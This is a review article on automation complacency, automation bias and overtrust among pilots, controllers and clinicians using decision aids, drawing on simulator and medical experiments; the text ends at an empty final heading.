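# Automation complacency and overtrust in time-critical decision support systems

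## Decision support under time pressure and the errors people make with it

A decision support system is a computer system that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses a situation or recommends an action, while leaving the person some say in the decision. Pilots, air traffic controllers, missile crews and doctors use such systems, often with only minutes or seconds to decide. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that these users often accept the system's output without checking it, sometimes even when their display shows evidence that it is wrong. The researchers call different parts of this problem automation complacency, automation bias and overtrust. The research developed in aviation, and a large share of the evidence now comes from medicine.

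When an engine catches fire on a twin-engine airliner shortly after take-off, a warning bell sounds, and the crew must work out which engine is burning and shut it down while they fly the aircraft and talk to the control tower. If they shut down the healthy engine, they have only the burning one to fly on. The evidence is in each engine's temperature, oil pressure and vibration readings on the instrument panel. A decision support system (an aid) can read all of these at once and recommend, for example, shutting down the left engine. The operator, who works with the aid and answers for the decision, can act on the recommendation at once or first compare it with the gauges, which takes some of the time the airline installed the aid to save.

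### How much of the decision the machine takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides this kind of work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a cockpit, sensors measure temperatures and pressures. Analysis of a rising temperature and a falling oil pressure leads to a diagnosis of fire in the left engine. The selected action is to shut down the engine, and a valve does this by cutting off the fuel. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. If they stop after the analysis, the pilots get a status display, which shows the situation and leaves the response to them. A command display also shows what to do. Pilots can follow a command display with very little situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what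 is likely to follow.

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale for the level of automation, or how much of a decision the machine takes over.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
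| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, with no regard to the person |

Levels 3 to 6 matter most here because each step up changes what a hurried pilot has to do. At level 3 the system shows several options, and the pilot must compare them before acting. At level 4 it shows one recommendation, and a pilot who wants an alternative has to work it out from the gauges. At level 5 the system carries out its recommendation, such as closing a fuel valve, when the pilot presses a single button. At level 6 it closes the valve after, say, ten seconds unless somebody intervenes, so a pilot who is too busy to check has in effect approved. From level 7 upwards the machine acts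 without giving the operator a chance to approve or veto. Researchers also combine the level with the number of stages that a machine handles into one ranking, the degree of automation, and they disagree over whether a higher degree makes people's errors worse.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, explained in 2004 why it is hard to divide work between people and machines when time is short. Full automation suits rigid tasks in which the machine rarely fails. In air traffic control and military command, conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable, so a person has to be there to catch its errors. Yet an aid that supplies a ready answer also makes that person less likely to catch them. Cummings called this automation bias, which occurs when a decision maker "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" after accepting a computer's solution as correct.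 Her cases included the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq War of 2003.

### Complacency, automation bias and overtrust

The terms overlap in much of the literature. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the single word "misuse" for overreliance on automation that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Most later authors distinguish between the two outcomes.

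Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. For example, if a temperature sensor in the right engine fails in mid-flight and a small amber light comes on, a complacent crew may not look at the light for ten minutes because the system has always worked and they have other things to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments to that date, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention with the one the machine supports.

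Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It occurs at the moment of decision, as when a pilot acts on an on-screen recommendation without checking the gauges. Overtrust is the attitude of trusting an aid more than its reliability warrants. Either can occur without the other. For example, a pilot who correctly believes that an aid is right nine times in ten may still skip the gauges for lack of time. Parasuraman and Manzey treated overtrust as the source of both complacency and automation bias, but other researchers have found only a weak link between what people believe about a machine and the errors they make with it.

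Those errors come in two forms. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the fire detector is broken, no bell sounds, and the crew does nothing while the oil temperature climbs. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as shutting down the left engine on the aid's recommendation when the right one is burning. People prone to one are not always prone to the other. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which centres on a systematic review, cites two experiments in which commission errors were more common and a 1997 aviation study with a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors.

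Neither error is enough to prove automation bias. A pilot who follows a faulty recommendation when every cockpit gauge agrees with it has made a mistake but has not ignored any evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) therefore define the bias as requiring contrary evidence to be present, and they distinguish two forms. In the weak form, the operator never consults the evidence, which they consider close to complacency and a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the operator is aware of the evidence but defers to the machine anyway. What human factors researchers call "looking without seeing" falls between the two forms. For example, a pilot may look at the right engine's temperature gauge without taking in the reading.

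Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors by operators whose workload was unreasonable. This rule makes sense for assigning blame, but it is awkward for studying errors under time pressure, because it could remove many of the cases that most need explaining and because experimenters generally count an overloaded participant's errors along with everyone else's.

### How researchers measure the effect

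In the basic experiment, participants work through a series of cases with an aid that is usually right, so they have some reason to rely on it. In a few cases, the experimenter makes the aid wrong but keeps the contrary evidence available. Researchers count how often participants follow the wrong advice. In some experiments, they also record whether participants opened or looked at the information that would have exposed the error.

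That count means little without an unaided baseline, which is how well comparable people do the same task without the aid. In an invented example, an aid picks the wrong engine in ten of 100 engine fires. One group of crews uses the aid, and another group faces the same fires with only the gauges.

| Wrong shutdowns | Aid right (90 fires) | Aid wrong (10 fires) | All 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
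| Crews without the aid | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Crews with the aid | 2 | 7 | 9 |

In the ten cases where the advice was bad, the aided crews made seven wrong shutdowns and the unaided crews made four, so the advice added three errors. The unaided crews may have erred because a fire with confusing sensor readings is hard for people as well as for computers. An investigator who looks only at the aided crews may blame the advice for all seven errors and report that bad advice misleads crews 70% of the time. Over all 100 fires, the aided crews made ten fewer errors than the unaided crews, so removing the aid to eliminate the bias would make flying more dangerous.

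According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots facing an engine fire an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. In a comparison group using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The automated checklist therefore accounts for a large increase of 50 percentage points, but not for the full 75%.

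Records from everyday practice usually don't show how doctors would have performed without the software. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a 2019 study of Swedish primary care, examined 988 patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The software was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients went on to receive anticoagulant drugs they should not have had. It is unclear how much of this harm came from the software's influence, because nobody knows how many of the 89 tracings the same doctors would have misread by themselves.

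A more direct way to measure the influence of advice is to have participants answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. The researcher counts how often people abandon a correct first answer for wrong advice. Goddard considers these "negative consultations" the clearest measure of automation bias because they exclude people who were wrong from the start. In four studies of doctors using text-based aids, they made up between 6% and 11% of cases. One of the four, from 1999, also counted changes in the other direction. After consulting the aid, doctors added the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%, a net gain of six percentage points.

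In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the same measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside the image. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%, although the experts' overall accuracy improved. People who look at the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice, so a few of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Measuring how many would require a group that answers twice without help.

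For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it outright. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average weight was 0.54. These numbers measure the influence of advice, which can be appropriate. Going halfway is generally sensible when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate.

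### How large the effect is

The figure quoted most often is a 26% rise in wrong decisions when clinicians see wrong advice. It comes from a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which Goddard's thesis describes at length. Later papers do not always credit that review; Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, attribute the figure to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. Goddard's search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria and only four were similar enough to pool. In those four, clinicians who saw wrong advice gave the corresponding wrong answer in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians without the advice. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

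The 26% is a relative increase, not the rate at which people follow bad advice. The absolute difference is about 12 percentage points, on hard tasks that the unaided groups failed more than 40% of the time. Goddard fairly calls the analysis "small, indicative". Three of the four studies concerned ECG readings, and the fourth compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, which is not quite a comparison of aided and unaided work. In all four, the advice was text that clinicians could read when they chose, and no alarm interrupted their other work, so the 26% is a poor guide to what happens when an alarm sounds in a cockpit.

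One of the four also shows that the measured effect of wrong advice can depend on which decision the researcher counts. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 hospital residents the same ECG, some with a false computer reading of acute ischemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle) and some with no computer reading. The false reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who had it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Goddard's pooled table lists 210 answers from these 105 residents, apparently by counting the interpretation and the treatment decision separately, which combines the tripled rate of recommending revascularization with an outcome that showed no significant change.

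Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, find evidence that automation bias persists in decisions made with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. They note that evidence from work with generative AI has grown since the January 2025 edition. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is much less urgent than responding to an engine fire, and Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have few long-term studies and limited access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

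In one clinical study, after clinicians had worked with AI support for several months, their ability to detect tumours without it was about 6% lower than before. An unaided baseline measured in people who already depend on an aid may therefore be lower than the one the aid originally had to improve on.

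## The view that people use machine advice as a mental shortcut

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, attributed these errors to people using a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, a simple rule that usually gives a good answer with little effort. In a cockpit, the rule would be that there is a fire if the computer reports one and no fire if it doesn't. Much of the later research builds on this explanation.

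Without an aid, a pilot has to compare the gauges to work out which engine is failing. With an aid, the pilot may have an answer before starting to look, and the search can seem unnecessary. The theory is attractive because the habit of skipping that search accounts for both commission errors, when the aid reports a fire that does not exist, and omission errors, when it misses a real one. The habit does not depend on inexperience. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, wrote that aids often short-circuit the way "even very experienced decision makers" have handled their tasks. If an aid has been right a thousand times, the pilot has had quick answers and come to no harm by leaving them unchecked.

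### Why people take the shortcut

The simplest reason people follow machine advice is to save effort. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who put no more thought into a decision than they feel they must. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

People also credit computers with superior ability, and some treat a computer as an authority to obey. Jovchevski and colleagues report that most participants in a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant at the same task. Such expectations can fall once people see the machine make mistakes. But when the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The experiment shows where an inflated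 belief in machines might come from, but expecting an aid to do well does not necessarily lead people to follow its advice.

Finally, people may put less effort into a shared task because they feel less responsible for it, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, cites a study in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Mosier and Skitka suggested that a computer can take the place of the other group members. That suggestion needs its own evidence, because a computer can't share the blame for a mistake as a colleague can.

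### The engine-fire checklist study

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared how crews in a simulator handled an engine shutdown with a paper checklist and with two electronic ones. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed when an item was complete and marked it automatically (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*).

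The rates of wrong shutdowns, 75% with the automatic checklist and 25% with paper, probably come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer's simulation used twelve crews from one airline, and the engine-fire results appear to come from the same simulation. If four crews used each checklist, three made the error with the automatic version and one with paper. Even if four of those eight crews would have made the error with either checklist, random assignment would put at least three of them in the automatic group about 24% of the time. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much an automatic checklist increases errors.

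Mosier and colleagues also compared crews working from memory with crews working from a checklist. They concluded that working from memory, like using an automatic checklist, discourages crews from gathering information. Since crews working from memory are not deferring to a machine, this suggests that any ready-made sequence of steps can discourage people from looking for evidence, which fits the idea of a shortcut better than that of excessive faith in computers.

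### Airline pilots and a false fire alert

For the 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues recruited airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. When the automation failed without alerting them, the pilots' omission error rate reached 55%. The researchers also made the engine display show a false fire message, after reminding the pilots that five other indicators could help confirm a real fire. All the pilots shut down the engine, or "virtually all" by Aviation Today's account. Yet in a later questionnaire, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

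The pilots broke their own rule, so the result is hard to explain as a disagreement about safe practice. But it rests on a single alert and a small sample. The researchers varied how accountable they made the pilots for their performance but gave all of them the automation, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Because pilots train to respond quickly to any fire warning, a false alarm from a simple bell or a colleague might have had the same effect.

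Mosier and colleagues found that 67% of the pilots later recalled supporting evidence that had not been there, and that they tended to "remember" the cues they would have expected with a real fire. A pilot who had knowingly overruled normal readings would presumably remember the conflict, so these false memories suggest that many of the pilots never noticed one. They may have misread the gauges at the time, or filled in the missing evidence when they recalled the event. Either way, people's own reports of whether they checked are unreliable.

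### The laboratory experiment with an unaided group

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that did have an unaided group. They gave 40 of 80 undergraduates an automated monitoring aid and had the other 40 rely on their instruments. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. The gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away for that long missed the event. There were 100 events, about one every 40 seconds.

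The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. It gave correct prompts for 88 events, no prompt for six and wrong directives for six. Skitka reports these averages per student:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | No comparison possible |
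| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The gap between 41% and 3% is the strongest evidence in these founding studies that an aid makes people miss things, because both groups faced the same six events. The 65% is harder to interpret. Students without an aid had no directives to follow, so we can't tell how much of this figure is due to the aid. It is still high, given that students could have refuted the advice by checking a reliable gauge or map. About 23% of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

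They did this without believing the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their reliance also improved their results overall. Compared with the unaided group, they gained about eleven correct responses when the aid was right and lost about two when it gave no prompt and four when it gave a wrong directive, for a net gain of about five.

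The experiment gives uneven support to the three proposed causes. In a questionnaire after the trials, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility had followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). So had students who believed the aid made them more accurate (0.59). Because the questions came after the trials, students who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. In a later experiment, two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors than people working alone, which is consistent with social loafing but does not establish it.

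There is less sign that the aided students saved effort by not checking. They found the task just as hard as the unaided students did and performed no better with the joystick. The joystick task also ran continuously, so some students may have missed events because they were busy with the target, rather than because they had chosen to let the aid do the checking.

### Telling a shortcut from overtrust

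Jovchevski and colleagues call Mosier and Skitka's view the cognitive-heuristic account and contrast it with an overtrust account, in which people follow a machine because they give it more authority than it deserves. The two accounts roughly match the weak and strong forms of automation bias. A pilot taking a shortcut does not look for contrary evidence, while a pilot who overtrusts the aid may see that evidence and follow the aid anyway. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two by putting the contrary evidence in plain view, which should remove most errors that come from not looking but leave those that come from overtrust.

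Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people discount evidence that conflicts with a computer. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang, smelling smoke and having to shut down one of two engines. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, and the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student made the choice 18 times, with the computer and the gauges each described as 50%, 80% or 90% reliable. On a scale from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges), the average was 0.01. When one source was described as more reliable, most students followed it. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people fail to look for conflicting evidence, rather than discounting it.

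The test does not quite justify this conclusion. Overtrust involves overestimating a machine's reliability, and Skitka told the students exactly how reliable each source was, so they were unlikely to make that mistake. The average also obscures the fact that some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The most common scores were around 0.33 and −0.33, equivalent to following the computer in 12 or 6 of the 18 choices.

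The scenarios suggested another explanation for commission errors. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to follow whichever source favored shutting down the reactor, whether it was the computer (an average of 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). They seemed to prefer doing something to doing nothing. In Skitka's simulator experiments, the aid's directives always called for action, so this preference may explain part of the 65%. It may also have contributed to the pilots' response to the false fire alert.

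Recording what people consult gives better evidence of a shortcut. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with prescribing without decision support. The researchers attributed this partly to students consulting less of the information that could have verified the advice.

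Jovchevski and colleagues base their case for overtrust partly on Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists. In 67 of 560 estimates, the pathologists adopted AI advice that contradicted their earlier judgment, and in 38 of those 67 they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. But the two estimates were weeks apart, and the pathologists may have examined the image less closely the second time because the AI's number was beside it, which would be a mental shortcut rather than overtrust.

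A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues avoids this problem. Participants studied a stranger's past choices in a game, judged whether the stranger would cooperate and then received advice before making their own choice. Among participants who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These participants had already assessed the evidence, so a failure to look at it cannot easily explain why they went against their own judgement. This is good evidence that overtrust exists, although a game between strangers is very different from an emergency.

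Both accounts may be right under different conditions. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted information they could easily see. When people had to work to find that information, their beliefs mattered much less than their effort and attention. *Bias in the Loop*, the large labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also found that both effort and attitudes mattered. Its participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Some had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, so their answers could not have been based on how they used the tool, whereas the answers to Skitka's questionnaire could have been.

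Reading and comparing the gauges in an emergency usually takes a pilot some effort, so the shortcut account probably explains more cockpit errors than overtrust does. To settle the matter, researchers would need to record which gauges a pilot looked at, what the pilot concluded from them and how reliable the pilot believed the aid to be.

### Deference to machines as a moral problem

Jovchevski and colleagues think the distinction also affects what the operator has done wrong. Their main concern is epistemic deference rather than the negligence of failing to look. Philosophers use the term for treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They argue that such deference interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

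One of their arguments about autonomy concerns consistency. A pilot who concludes that the right engine is burning, but shuts down the left one because the computer recommends it, may be acting on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible. Another argument is that people may stop regarding themselves as legitimate decision makers if their workplace encourages them to overtrust its machines.

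One objection is that an unsure operator may be rational to follow a machine with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, but defers to an AI system that rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with the applicant's kind of irregular income. They say the officer's decision was biased if it turns out to be wrong.

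The example is persuasive because the officer had reason to doubt the system in that particular case. A pilot may have no comparable reason to doubt a particular fire alert, and one bad outcome does not prove that the pilot trusted the aid too much. Even an aid that is right 94% of the time will sometimes mislead a sensible user. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. That exception could cover many decisions in an emergency.

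People can also defer to a machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict a person's future behaviour. They still preferred to use the tools because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

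## The view that attention moves away from what the machine covers

In their 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey place more emphasis on the operator's other tasks. A busy operator cannot watch everything at once, so the manual tasks get most of the attention and the automated one gets less. A crew flying by hand through turbulence while talking to the tower cannot put off either job, but they may check the engine gauges less because a computer is already monitoring the engines. In this account, trust contributes to the shift, because looking away from the gauges seems safer when the computer appears dependable.

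The attention view and the mental-shortcut view both predict that busy pilots will neglect the gauges, but they differ about a pilot with nothing else to do. On the mental-shortcut view, people skip the gauges because the computer has already supplied an answer, so a pilot with time to spare should skip them too. On the attention view, people skip the gauges because other tasks draw their attention away, so the same pilot should read them and catch nearly every failure.

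### The flight-task experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the idea in two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

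Participants with a constant routine detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether the routine was constant or variable.

The participants who caught 82% of the failures had the same manual tasks as those who caught 33%, so the workload left enough time to find most failures and cannot fully explain the lower figure. High reliability cannot fully explain it either, because some people in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor. People may stay curious about a routine whose performance changes every ten minutes, but get used to a predictable one even if it is predictably bad. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea that trust guides the shift in attention, since people should have little trust in a routine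 that keeps missing malfunctions.

Failures were also far more common in this experiment than in a real cockpit, where a pilot may go years without seeing one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had people monitor an automated system for a single failure. Participants with competing tasks were less likely to catch the failure if it happened late in the session than if it happened early, as one would expect if attention drifts during uneventful use. But people who watch a screen for rare signals tend to get worse over time even without automation, so automation may explain only part of the decline.

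### Looking at the wrong place, and looking without seeing

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An aid helped them detect conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. With a reliable aid, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. With an imperfect one, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than with no aid.

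The researchers also tracked the controllers' eye movements. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. This is more direct evidence about attention than a count of errors, and it comes from professionals. But it concerns only one conflict, and it does not establish that the aid made anyone look at the radar less, since some controllers may scan it less than others anyway.

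People can miss an automated system's failures even when its display is where they are already looking, so designers cannot solve the problem just by moving the display there. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the display for the automated task over the display for the manual one, and participants still missed failures. A possible explanation is inattentional blindness, which means missing something in plain view because one's attention is on something else.

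### The simulated space-station task

Looking without seeing is hard to study in a cockpit, because all the gauges are always visible and a researcher can only guess which ones a pilot has read. Manzey's group in Berlin used a task in which people have to ask for each reading. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the task in detail. Participants supervise the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks.

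When that happens, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts counting. The participant has to work out the cause and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the damaged subsystem by hand. If the repair was correct, the alarm turns green. If not, it stays red and the participant has to keep the subsystem stable until a correct repair is complete. The participant also has two smaller jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

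An aid displays a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. To check it, participants click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. The computer logs every click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings confirm each diagnosis. A simple fault takes two readings and a moderately complex one takes three or four. The most complex faults take two readings plus two adjustments to the system, because two different faults look the same until the operator intervenes.

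Manzey and colleagues gave this task to 56 engineering students, after a training session of more than four hours in which they learned to diagnose the faults themselves. Fourteen students worked without an aid. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they took over. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth wrongly.

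Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard, and the wrong advice accounts for most of the errors. The aid still reduced errors over the whole experiment. Unaided students misdiagnosed about 9% of the other 18 faults, or between one and two each, while aided students misdiagnosed almost none.

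Surprisingly, the click logs showed that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. While the aid was working properly, the aided students had opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, so by the usual measure most of them were checking well.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that some of those who accepted it still carried out the checks they had learned in training but no longer paid attention to what they saw. The timing data support this only indirectly, because the comparison combines the 11 students who opened everything with the seven who did not. It also cannot distinguish students who missed the contradiction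 from those who saw it and quickly dismissed it.

### Three routes to following wrong advice

To separate those possibilities, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave the task to another 88 engineering students and stopped the simulation as soon as each one had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The students then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. The researchers compared the answers with the click logs. (Manzey and colleagues present the same experiment as the second of the two in their 2012 paper, so it counts only once.)

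Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. One had opened them all and accurately reported the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

An operator can make a commission error by not checking fully, by checking without taking in the result, or by taking in the evidence and then discounting it. The shortcut view predicts incomplete checking, although a shift of attention to other tasks could also explain it. The overtrust view predicts discounting. Neither view readily explains why some operators open every reading but don't absorb it. If they wanted to save effort, they could have left the readings unopened, and if they had decided to trust the aid over the readings, they should have been able to report the evidence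 they were overruling.

The strongest evidence for the attention view comes from only four students, who checked without taking in the result. The questions do not seem to have been too difficult, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. That comparison is slightly unfair, however, because a person who has just discovered a contradiction has studied the numbers and has good reason to remember them.

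The students' answers may also reflect faulty memory. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. It was actually much lower. The airline pilots in the false fire alert study similarly recalled signs of fire that had not been there. Stopping the simulation immediately leaves less time for a memory to change than a later questionnaire does, but a student could still have noticed the low flow, dismissed it and seconds later remembered a normal one. To rule this out, researchers would need a measure taken while the person is looking.

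Even so, discounting appears to be rare in this task. At most five of the 11 students did it, and probably only one. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and the students had practised interpreting them. Where the evidence is more ambiguous, as with a blurred scan or a stranger's likely behaviour in a game, people can more easily see it and still discount it, so overtrust may play a larger part.

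### How uneventful use can breed carelessness

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings in their integrated model of complacency and automation bias. It starts with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to pay less attention when working with a particular machine. This tendency depends on the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is, and on the person, including their attitudes towards technology. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the circumstances. A pilot with high complacency potential may still read every gauge on a quiet flight, but is likely to read fewer when tired or busy with other tasks.

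Once attention has shifted, the pilot may skip some gauges or look at them without taking in the readings. Either way, the pilot knows less about the state of the engines, which does no harm until the automation is wrong.

Two feedback loops connect the outcome to the pilot's later behaviour. On most flights the automation is right, so a pilot who skipped the gauges has saved time without any harm and is more likely to skip them again. Researchers call this learned carelessness. In the other loop, a pilot who discovers that the automation was wrong trusts it less and pays it more attention afterwards.

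The loops imply that operators may be least attentive when a reliable aid fails, because carelessness has had longer to build up and there have been fewer failures to correct it.

Reichenbach and colleagues designed their experiment to test both loops. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. In each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others received 20. The table shows how many students followed the critical diagnosis.

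| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

The results support the loop in which a failure restores caution. Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. If an earlier failure made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time, so the finding is only suggestive. Similar results from an earlier study with the same task make it more credible.

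The table shows no sign of learned carelessness. Among students who had not yet seen a failure, the error rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference could easily be chance. These students also did not significantly reduce their checking as the session went on. In the 2012 paper's other experiment, students did open fewer readings over time, but the ones they gave up were useful rather than necessary, which is closer to learning the job than to getting careless.

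This does not refute the model. The longest sessions included only about two hours of work with the aid, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits develop over months or years in real jobs. The students had also just been warned to check every diagnosis. The 1993 flight task, in which detection was worse after about 20 minutes with a constant routine, is better evidence that the effect builds up over time. People may abandon passive monitoring sooner than a checking procedure they have just learned, but no direct comparison has shown this.

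### Whether the first failure is the most dangerous

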